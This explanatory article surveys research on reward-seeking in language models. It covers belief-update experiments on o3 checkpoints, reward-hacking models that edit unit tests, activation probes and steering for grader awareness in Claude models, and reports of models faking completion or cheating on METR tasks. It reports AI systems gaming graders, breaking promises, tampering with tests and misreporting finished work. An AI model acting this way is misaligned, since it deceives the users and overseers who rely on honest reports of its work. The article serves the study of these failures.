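One invented screencast script includes the claim that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96 per cent of code quality checks. In an invented staff meeting transcript, a speaker reports that Sam Altman thinks double quotes reflect the company's core values. The documents never show an AI system following these preferences, because a model could then imitate that system without caring about anyone's preferences.

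The researchers chose minor matters of style. Besides comprehensions versus ordinary for-loops, they used single versus double quotation marks, and code that catches its own errors versus code that stops on an error. A programmer has no strong reason to prefer either option in these pairs, so a change in style is easier to attribute to the belief.

Their first attempts used documents about one party at a time, and failed. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. Each model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU regulation required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with European law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please the leadership.

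Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It is as much a sensible inference as a flaw in the method, since an employee who learns that inspectors favour a certain form may guess that the boss does too. But a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader prefers them might be doing so to serve the user rather than the grader.

### The contrastive gap

The experiments set the grader's preference against a conflicting one from another source. For example, one copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy sees about 9,200 documents, half for each side, with closely matched amounts of text. The other sources are users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which is a control because it should matter little when a model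 is writing code.

Write G for the grader, D for its opponent, f for a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f for the alternative. R is the rate at which a copy's code shows feature f. The contrastive gap is

R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

If the model uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model whose preference for comprehensions doesn't depend on the grader will use them equally often in both copies, so its gap will be zero.

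Percentage points can mislead near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent and a rise from 90 to 99 per cent are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11. The researchers therefore also report the gap in log-odds, where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)):

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − logit R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

The two rises are then 0.36 and 2.4. They first add one imaginary sample with the feature and one without, to keep the logarithm finite when every sample shows the feature.

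The gap measures how much more the grader's wishes influence the model than its opponent's do. Suppose the model's own taste sets the log-odds of comprehensions at b. Believing that the grader wants comprehensions adds g, and believing that it wants loops subtracts g. The opponent's wishes shift the log-odds in the same way, by d. The first copy's log-odds are then b + g − d, the second copy's are b − g + d, and the difference is 2(g − d). The model's taste cancels out, but so does anything that increases g and d equally. A gap of zero may therefore mean that the model ignores both the grader and its opponent, or that it gives them equal weight. A growing gap may mean that the grader matters more, or that its opponent matters less.

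### Models with a known favourite

To check the method against a known answer, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that party in a workspace with conflicting requests and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts to remove the instruction and present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the rewritten attempts.

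On short Python problems, the contrastive gap pointed to the right party for all three models. The grader-pleasing model had an 81-point gap against the user on comprehensions. On three other coding tests, the gap also pointed to the right party for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but for the user-pleasing model it leaned slightly towards the grader.

The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome that tendency. The user-pleasing model also named its intended favourite on only 82 per cent of direct questions, against 99 and 94 per cent for the other two models. This explanation is plausible, but their other check is evidence against it. In new workspace conflicts, the user-pleasing model took its favourite's side in 72 per cent of 54 cases, slightly more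 often than either of the other two. The method can evidently understate a model's loyalty to users on some tests, which matters when a result seems to show that a model prefers the grader.

This validation also shows that training on the documents changed the models' beliefs but also weakened the preferences it was meant to measure. After the training, the three models acted for their favourites in only 37 to 46 per cent of the workspace conflicts, down from 67 to 72 per cent, though their favourites remained well ahead of the other parties.

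### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the part of o3's training during which metagaming had risen. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions, for a total of 144. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against every other party. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

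Comparing the pairs helps resolve the ambiguity in g − d. The pattern could arise because the grader's influence grew, or because users, leadership and EU law all lost influence by similar amounts. The first explanation is much simpler, especially since a fictional law about code style presumably had little influence to lose. The pairing with leadership also rules out an innocent explanation of the result for users, that the model follows OpenAI's grader because it treats the grader's preferences as OpenAI's.

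The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on exercises from a standard coding benchmark and on problems that came with an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why the results differed.

Quotation marks are harmless, so they also applied the method to honesty. In the promise-keeping task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool, so it can finish only by breaking its promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the resulting gaps.

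| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The gap in the log-falsification test was also small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

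The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it trained on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. It had apparently been acting as though graders rewarded only finished work, which is a reasonable guess after training on many tasks with automatic checks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because all of them discuss honesty so much.

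In one late transcript, the model recalled a passage saying that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered admitting that it could not finish, but predicted that the grader would fail this because the grader runs unit tests, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, but it has the structure of explicit planning for reward, because the model considers an option, predicts the verdict and rejects the option based on that prediction. The 78-point gap makes it harder to dismiss such passages as mere talk, since changing the model's belief changed its behaviour.

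The honesty experiment is weaker than the style experiments in one respect. It set the grader's preference only against leadership's, so the gap could have widened partly because the model gave less weight to leadership as training went on. The style results make this less likely but don't rule it out.

### Reward hackers with different motives

If training on hacks teaches a model only particular tricks, it should not make the model give more weight to a grader's preference about quotation marks. Redwood Research supplied two models to test this, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, both had learned to edit the unit tests instead of solving the problem, a trick the invented documents never mentioned.

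| Model | Average gap before hacking training | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These are gaps in the grader's favour on comprehensions, averaged over the three opponents. Training seems to have made the gpt-oss-120b hacker generally inclined to give graders what they prefer. Kimi changed in the same direction but far less, and its style gaps in the promise-keeping task were small or negative, with wide margins of error. Redwood already had the impression that the training affected the Kimi model less and that the model reasoned less explicitly about reward.

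Part of the difference may come from the documents, which describe the graders and leadership of OpenAI, a company Kimi has no particular reason to obey. But the results also fit the view that models can arrive at the same hack in different ways. Editing tests looks more like a learned habit in a model that barely responds to a grader's other preferences than in one that does respond to them.

### How close this comes to outcome devaluation

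The contrastive experiments share the logic of the devaluation tests on rats, in which the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately. The o3 checkpoints learned to write code in one kind of training and learned about the grader's preferences in another. They were not rewarded for list comprehensions or honesty after their beliefs changed. A model acting purely from habit would have written code as before, so the late checkpoint's behaviour must depend on a representation of reward.

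In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed something similar in a model built for the purpose. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the ones they had left out, which it knew only from the documents and had never been rewarded for exploiting. The experiment shows that a language model can plan from a belief about its grader, but because the researchers deliberately taught the model to exploit the other biases, it does not show that ordinary training leads to such planning.

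This experiment differs from the rat experiments in two important ways. First, finetuning changes weights throughout the network, and may change behaviour directly as well as through beliefs. A rat's aversion to pellets is easier to separate from its lever pressing, although this is not a difference in principle, since rats also learn through physical changes in the brain. Second, a document that praises list comprehensions also makes the phrase and the code more familiar to the model. The opposing documents balance this, since both copies are trained on praise of both styles.

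The other difference is that devaluation makes the outcome worthless, whereas these documents leave the reward's value intact and change which action earns it. They are closer to the experiment in which pressing a lever began to delay the sucrose. To reproduce the poisoned pellets with a language model, an experimenter would convince the model that high scores no longer had any effect, perhaps because the grader was disconnected, and see whether it stopped trying to get them. A model with a habitual goal of satisfying graders would pass the contrastive test but might fail this one. The experiments with these documents can't distinguish such a model from one that pursues reward for a reason.

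### Doubts about the measurement

An implanted belief can influence a model's choice only if the model recalls it at the time, and the models often did not. In early experiments, they answered questions about the invented preferences correctly but ignored them when writing code. Højmark and colleagues then removed two features of the usual recipe that keep implanted facts from surfacing everywhere, a marker at the start of each document and a share of ordinary web text. Recall still remained low during some tasks. A model that shows no gap may therefore resemble the thirsty rats that had not yet tasted the sucrose again, in that its new knowledge does not yet affect its choices.

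Recall was also uneven. The leadership-pleasing model recalled what EU law required in only 27 per cent of cases where leadership and EU law were opposed, though training on the same documents without the opposing half restored its recall. In one o3 transcript, the model recalled the grader's preference for single quotes but not leadership's preference for double quotes, so it followed the grader without facing a conflict. Such a case still counts as reward-seeking, but it is a milder finding than one in which the model recalls both preferences and follows the grader's. The average gap includes both kinds of case.

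A rising gap could also mean that later checkpoints learn documents better, or that they reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* rejects both explanations as inadequate. The flat results for other parties support that judgement, since better memory should help with everything the documents describe. But those results don't rule out a change in what the model recalls first, and training on thousands of graded tasks might well make it recall the grader more readily.

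Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. That spread is small compared with a gap of 78 points, but the repeats used an earlier recipe and shared more than four-fifths of their documents. The researchers also had to adjust the recipe extensively before it worked reliably, so a null result in a new model might just mean that the recipe doesn't suit that model.

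The most important limit on the o3 results is that the checkpoints, which the public never used, had received no safety training. Safety training might have raised the influence of users and leadership, and the released o3 did game Schoen's number task less. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, Schoen regards the main open question as how much of the tendency safety training removed and how much it hid, and he is confident that it didn't remove all of it. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, provides some evidence from a finished model. It had a 33-point gap in the grader's favour before anyone taught it to hack, but that gap comes from one style feature on short problems.

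The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short, whereas the researchers are concerned about long projects where nobody can check each step. They doubt the method will keep working, because a more capable model with a consistent picture of the world might notice that the implanted facts don't fit and hide its real preferences. They found no clear case of this when they searched the transcripts for doubts about those facts.

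### Approval as an end or as a means

A common reaction to the late o3 checkpoint was that it was only pursuing reward on the current task, which would make it less worrying than a model with long-term plans. One commenter on the toy environment thought the model's crude gaming supported this view, because a schemer that hoped to influence the world after deployment would be foolish to follow such an obvious hint. Doing so would reveal its misalignment for almost no benefit and prompt its developers to retrain it.

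Schoen replied that nobody can tell what the model is. Its reasoning doesn't show it knowingly revealing itself for a quick reward, because it often convinces itself that nobody will catch it or that the designers intended the behaviour. A schemer also might not have much to lose. Developers often deploy models that misbehave on small tests, so it might correctly predict that gaming a toy task wouldn't lead to retraining that would change its goals. And a model with a long-term goal might go straight for reward out of habit if doing so had worked throughout training.

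The commenter is right that open gaming is evidence against the model being a careful schemer, and Schoen also doubts that a model this limited was coherently pursuing a long-term plan. But his last point undermines the inference from behaviour to motive, since a habit no longer reveals the goal that first produced it. The usual next step would be to test whether the model is honest about its aims when honesty would put it at a disadvantage, but Schoen found that almost any question touching on reward led this model to speculate at length about what its questioners wanted it to think.

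### Whether any model pursues the signal itself

In all the contrastive experiments, the documents described what the grader favours. None of the experiments gave the model a way to change its score directly. They therefore show that the late checkpoint plans for the grader's verdict, but not that it cares about the number in the training program.

The best-known test of that is now two years old. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly bold forms of gaming. It began with flattering a user's political views and went on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then placed the model in a new task where it could see and edit the code that calculated its own reward. After the full series, the model rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also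 edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. (Turner, who uses the experiment as evidence for his view, gives a lower count of 8 in about 33,000.)

A rate of 0.14 per cent is weak evidence of a general desire for reward. But the comparison model's rate was zero, which suggests that practice at milder gaming created the tendency. The low rate may also reflect the limited abilities of models in 2024, since a model must notice and understand the opportunity before it can try to exploit it.

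Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser comes with conditions for failure. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system meets three criteria:

- Given a clear choice, it raises the reward signal without completing the task, in preference to completing the task without raising the signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
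- This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instructions to maximise reward and no demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find an unintended solution.

No experiment described here meets all three, though each criterion has at least one result that comes close.

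| Result | Reward over the completed task | From standard training | Influences the signal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3, number tasks | Makes this choice, but only in one narrow kind of task | Yes | No |
| Late o3, broken promises | Not tested, since breaking the promise also completes the task | Yes, apart from the implanted beliefs | No |
| gpt-oss-120b hacker | Chooses passing tests over solving problems, but only in coding | Debatable, since the tasks let models edit the tests | Arguably, since it edits the tests |
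| Denison's model | No, it tampers in 0.14% of trials | Debatable, since the tasks invited gaming | Yes |

The 87 per cent figure is above Turner's threshold, but it doesn't count towards the first criterion. In the promise-keeping task, the model gives up its honesty to get both the grader's reward and the finished work, so the task doesn't separate the two. The number tasks do separate reward from the user's request, and the late checkpoint sometimes chose reward. But giving an even number only satisfies the rule that the prompt describes and doesn't interfere with the scoring.

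The hacker based on gpt-oss-120b is the hardest case for Turner to explain. Editing a test file goes further than hardcoding the expected outputs because it changes how the grader reaches its verdict, and the contrastive gap suggests that the model does this out of a broad interest in graders. Turner could answer that the model learned one rewarded way to pass in tasks where it could edit the test files, and that nobody has shown it would choose reward over results elsewhere.

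The o3 results do not refute Turner's prediction, because planning for a grader's verdict is not enough to meet his criteria. But they weaken the broader expectation, which many people drew from his 2022 essay, that reward would shape a model's habits without becoming something the model reasons towards.

Turner also made a narrower prediction about the cause. He would want one of three kinds of evidence that a reward optimiser was not merely imitating AI systems described in its training data: the same result in a model trained without any text about AI, the same result after researchers had reliably removed the stereotype, or a convincing analysis that traced the result to reinforcement learning alone. Højmark and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because every model they tested had already learned in pretraining what a grader was and how a misbehaving AI might treat one.

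## Signs of graders and reward inside the network

The belief-change experiments provided behavioural evidence that o3 represented its grader. Researchers can also look for such a representation directly in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. Later layers use these numbers to compute what to write next. If a model uses information about a grader without writing it down, the activations must carry that information.

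### Reading activations and changing them

Probes, the simple classifiers that researchers used on the Sokoban agent, also work on language models. One way to build one is to record the activations on two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as whether someone will grade the assistant's code, and subtract one set from the other. Call the difference v. For a new activation h, and an average activation h̄, the probe's score is

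score = (h − h̄) · v / (‖h − h̄‖ ‖v‖)

The score is close to 1 if the activation differs from the average in the direction of v, and close to 0 if the difference is perpendicular to v. An activation monitor runs probes or similar tools over many transcripts and flags unusual ones for review.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To suppress a concept, researchers replace h with h − αv, where α sets the strength, and let the model continue from there.

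A high probe score shows only a correlation. Graded tasks often have long, overly particular instructions, so a probe for grading might be detecting that style of instruction instead. As with the Sokoban agent, only an intervention can show that the network uses the information a probe detects.

Anthropic also uses a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which includes a network that translates an activation into a short English description. Researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, but the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic cautions that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with some concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

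### Guesses about graders in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports how the model was tested, describes early training snapshots that speculated about graders in tasks that never mentioned grading. Most of these tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. The tasks contained hints that no ordinary user was present, such as a machine with only one usable application.

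In one task, the model had to schedule a social media post and keep hashtags out of the main text. It considered whether a grader would look for a signature containing the hashtag, reread the instructions, and listed four things the grader probably checked. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and didn't ask the user about the problem.

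Anthropic finds these cases concerning because they imply that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. The lesson example supports this reading better than the hashtag example, in which thinking about the grader led the model back to what the user had asked for. Anthropic saw no clear examples of such open reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its success than earlier models. But in one biological-risk test, a version without the usual safeguards faced two conflicting requirements and favoured the one it thought a grader could check more easily.

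Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning to look for awareness of graders that the model didn't write down. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode, translated the activations at those tokens into descriptions, and had a Claude model judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5 per cent of episodes, they found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. A further check classed 0.5 per cent of all episodes as exploitative, meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. That figure includes episodes whose prompts referred to grading, where such thoughts are less surprising.

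Sampling 50 tokens per episode can make the measured rate too high or too low. Suppose one flagged token is enough to flag an episode, and errors on different tokens are independent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, of episodes in which the model had no awareness of a grader. But if a model was aware of its grader on 1 per cent of the tokens in an episode, even a perfect classifier would detect this only about 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks the 5 per cent figure could be too low and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. Early experiments gave the researchers some confidence that the translation tool had not simply invented the awareness.

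An omission from the model's chain of thought doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything. Technical errors exposed the chain of thought to training pressure in only about 0.1 per cent of episodes, and the loan-officer experiment showed that a model can learn from reward without writing down what it has learned.

### Where grader awareness appeared in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights but have different safeguards, contains a fuller study. Anthropic ran it on another version of the model and warns that results for the released one could differ significantly. The researchers sorted coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit a language-model grader, judging this from the prompts and from what each environment rewarded.

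They again sampled 50 tokens and found more grader awareness in the high-risk environments. Most of it was what they call nominal, such as registering that a grader existed. Exploitative awareness, in which the model considered how the grader would interpret its actions, occurred almost exclusively in the high-risk environments. The model almost never wrote down either kind.

Højmark and colleagues summarise this as a model increasingly tracking whether it can exploit its environment for reward. The published evidence supports a narrower claim, because Anthropic's researchers decided which environments counted as exploitable and did not report finding a representation of exploitability in the network. The model may have recognised features that the high-risk environments share, such as prompt style, without judging how easy each grader would be to fool.

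Probes gave some support to the translated descriptions. Anthropic built the probes from short prompts about an assistant writing code, some of which mentioned grading or a language-model judge. Probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, higher on transcripts that the first method had marked as grader-aware. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, failed to measure grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder had no suitable features or that the researchers' labelling method missed them.

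Both nominal and exploitative awareness rose during training, mostly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more. A monitor that checked the written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines or instructions also flagged more episodes over time, though far fewer than the activation method did. Such references may be a sign that the model was guessing at a grader's criteria.

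In one transcript, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in a project's version history and used it, which nothing in the task forbade. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that someone would grade the task and presented using the solution as ordinary engineering. The translated activations, however, described reasoning that had to look like good practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". This suggests that the model represented its own justification as an excuse. But the written reasoning had already mentioned matching the reference solution, so the translation tool may have elaborated on nearby text.

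### Steering away from thoughts of the grader

To test whether grader awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it in a random sample of the high-risk environments. They built three steering vectors by comparing a plain prompt about writing code with prompts in which the assistant was being graded or was exploiting a language-model judge. As a control, they made another vector from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

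The researchers measured how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Suppressing grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour, and the vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered it most. The researchers did not measure other effects, but found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions and had little effect on their content.

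This is good evidence that the model used the representation, since changing it changed behaviour that training had rewarded. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether steering also made the model worse at everything. Anthropic reports choosing a steering strength that did only negligible damage to output quality. This precaution matters because earlier experiments that suppressed Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested had noticeably degraded its output. In those experiments, vectors from unrelated sentences also increased misaligned behaviour, though less than the real vectors did, and one reduced written awareness of being tested about as much as the real ones. Since arbitrary steering can have effects that look meaningful, a single sentence about a train is a rather weak control.

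Even if steering affected only grader awareness, the result wouldn't show that the model was planning for reward. The model may write declarations of obedience because it predicts that a grader will like them, or it may simply have a habit of writing them whenever a situation seems graded. Suppressing awareness of the grader would reduce the declarations in both cases. Similarly, if a rat has learned to press a lever whenever a light is on, switching off the light will reduce pressing whether the rat is acting from habit or expecting food. Distinguishing planning from habit would require changing what the model believes the grader likes, as in the belief-change experiments.

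Anthropic also found little grader awareness when its employees used the model for real coding work. This is consistent with *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which points out that a model might use its idea of a grader on tasks resembling its training and follow other rules in ordinary conversation. But grader awareness explains only part of the difference between training and use, because the three habits also seem to depend on other features of the prompts. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less common and reward fell, while grader awareness decreased only modestly.

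Anthropic did not test whether strengthening grader awareness increases cheating. The researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies when they suppressed grader awareness, and they suggest that their other tests would probably have revealed a broad harmful effect. That argument is weaker if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

### Agreement between the measurements

Researchers have no answer key for checking a monitor of grader awareness, so they have to check whether different methods agree. Anthropic measured a related quantity, awareness of being evaluated, in Mythos 5 with probes, with translated activations, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods could distinguish tests from real use, but the correlations between them were small. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave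 scores similar to those for real use, while the other two methods found much more awareness. The methods may be picking up different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be inaccurate.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the evaluators in Anthropic's tests are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This concern applies to the grader-awareness figures, because a Claude model decided which descriptions counted. The probes provide a partial check, since their scores come from a formula rather than another model's judgement. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the work because they don't have the weights or the training environments.

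### Expected success without a grader

A network might also represent reward as a quantity, without representing who awards it. In the Q-learning update given earlier, the term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the agent predicted. If an agent predicts 0.5 for an option that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, the error is 0.5, whereas a prediction of 0.9 would give an error of 0.1.

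Demircan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. They gave the model simple reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt and used sparse autoencoders to separate its activations into features. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors, and intervening on those features showed that they helped the model calculate errors and values. Llama had developed them by learning to predict text, so finding such features in a model does not show that reinforcement learning produced them. The rewards were also visible in the prompt, unlike those in ordinary training.

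A model can estimate its chance of success without representing a grader. After checking its algebra, for instance, it may represent its answer as 90 per cent likely to be right. It could also represent a grader's criteria in detail without estimating how well its answer meets them. A model that does both might still not use them to choose what to do. The Sokoban agent, for example, calculated its expected reward but chose its moves through a separate output.

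Planning for reward requires a connection between these parts. Suppose a model is choosing between two Fibonacci functions: one that works for every n but may be too slow, and a shortcut that works only for 0, 1 and 10. If it believes the tests cover only those three inputs, it might give the shortcut a 95 per cent chance of passing and the general function 80 per cent. A model that plans for reward would choose the shortcut. If it came to believe the tests also included 20, its estimate for the shortcut should fall sharply and it should choose the general function.

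An experimenter could test that connection by changing the belief while using steering to hold the estimate for the shortcut at its old value. If the model uses that estimate to choose, it should keep choosing the shortcut even though it now believes the shortcut will fail one of the tests. If it switches to the general function anyway, the new belief must be affecting its choice in some other way.

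## Whether deployed agents show habits or pursuit of reward

People who use these models at work can't steer their activations or retrain their beliefs, so they have to judge from what a model does, and perhaps some of its reasoning, whether it is following habits or working towards a score. In 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that nearly all the faults people meet in everyday use are habits. He accepts that the same models pursue scores in other settings, and he spends much of his essay trying to explain how both can be true.

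### Reflexes and pursuit

He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how a behaviour responds to new information in the prompt or conversation. A reflex stays the same even when the information makes it pointless, whereas pursuit changes to keep serving its goal. He thinks pursuit usually needs reasoning and reflexes don't, but he prefers to define the distinction by behaviour because a model can reason without writing anything. Outcome devaluation tests for a closely similar distinction.

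One of his examples is a hypothetical in which every training environment has the same security flaw and one command always exploits it. A model with a reflex would start each session by running that command, even on a user's machine where it always fails, and would give inconsistent explanations when asked why. A model that had learned to look for flaws would notice the failure and try something else.

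His main real example is Claude Fable 5's habit of advertising its own good conduct, which became less common when Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of graders. When a user objects to these remarks, Fable can explain accurately and in detail why they don't work on that user, but it keeps making them. He guesses that a language model judge used in training accepted the same phrases in every context, so Fable never had to connect them with the person reading.

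This is good evidence that Fable isn't using the phrases to win over the user, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to satisfy a grader. In a footnote, nostalgebraist observes that a judge who measured the user's satisfaction would notice an annoyed user, so the real judge probably just checks for the phrases. But a model planning for a judge that checks for the phrases would also keep using them.

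| What changes | Reflex | Aims to please the user | Aims to satisfy an imagined grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says the phrases are annoying | Continues | Stops | Continues, if it thinks the grader still likes them |
| The model learns that graders penalise the phrases | Continues | Continues, if it thinks the user likes them | Stops |

Everyday use mostly involves the change in the top row, which can't show whether a behavior is a reflex or planned for a grader. The belief-change experiments tested the other kind of change on code style, but nobody appears to have tested it on Fable's verbal habits.

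### Greenblatt's account of unfinished work

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a wider range of faults in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, though newer models have since come out. The models he used often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems in their work. They also cheated on very hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, and in some kinds of these tasks they did so well over half the time.

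For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said that it hadn't.

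His instructions to overcome a bias towards stopping early often failed, so he added a checklist, and then a program that wouldn't let the model exit until it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed everything. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. It also cited time limits that didn't exist, and when he closed one loophole it often found another. Finally, he used separate AI reviewers, which mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated.

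nostalgebraist considers these behaviours reflexes because they persist even though they plainly don't please the user. Greenblatt partly agrees. He sees a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, but suspects that a mix of motives and rules of thumb drives most of it, rather than a single coherent aim.

The excuses are hard to explain as a simple reflex, since they changed with the obstacle. The model also dismissed complaints from AI reviewers that it would have acted on if a human had even hinted at them. But a model that was steadily planning to look successful would be unlikely to admit its failures as soon as someone asked. It might do so if it expected graders to punish a direct lie more than an omission, but that would require a rather elaborate plan. A habitual goal fits better. On this account, the model would have a learned urge to finish that doesn't respond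 to reasons, and would use some ingenuity to satisfy it.

The timing may also point to habit. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, which makes sense if running out of room had reduced its reward in training. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large, at one million tokens, but tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000. A model planning around the limit would probably have used more of the space, although a penalty for long answers during training could also explain the early stop.

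### What Schoen disputes

Bronson Schoen, who had studied metagaming in o3, replied that the evidence across models contradicts the essay. He cited the belief-change experiments by Højmark and colleagues, which he had worked on, as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. He also thought nostalgebraist relied too heavily on personal experience. Schoen's own experience was closer to Greenblatt's. He believed most people would agree that models hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding, and said nobody claims they do it all the time.

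nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced that models adapt to their beliefs about graders, and had cited the same experiments himself. He also found it plausible that hacking is fairly common in ordinary coding. He argued that context determines which behaviour appears. Schoen considered this a far weaker claim than the one the essay seems to make.

Schoen has a point, because the essay also claims that the undesirable effects of training in routine use are "pretty much entirely" reflexes. Neither side has measured what share are reflexes. Measuring it would require testing how many everyday faults change when a model's beliefs about its grader change. The belief-change experiments show that some behaviour changes this way, but they didn't test everyday faults.

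### GPT-5.6 Sol under evaluation

The contrast that prompted the essay is sharpest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nostalgebraist uses almost every day. He says he has never seen it cheat. Much of his work with it is discussion of software design, where it is hard to say what cheating would mean, but he says he hasn't seen it cheat on coding tasks either, and that he often watches how it uses its tools.

By contrast, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

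The cheating made it almost impossible to measure Sol's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
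| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest informative tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

METR's definition covers habits as well as plans. Finding out about hidden tests looks more like pursuit of reward, because the information is useful only if it affects a later submission. But METR doesn't report what Sol did with the information, and a model could have learned such probing as a habit. METR did observe substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. It didn't publish a cheating rate, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

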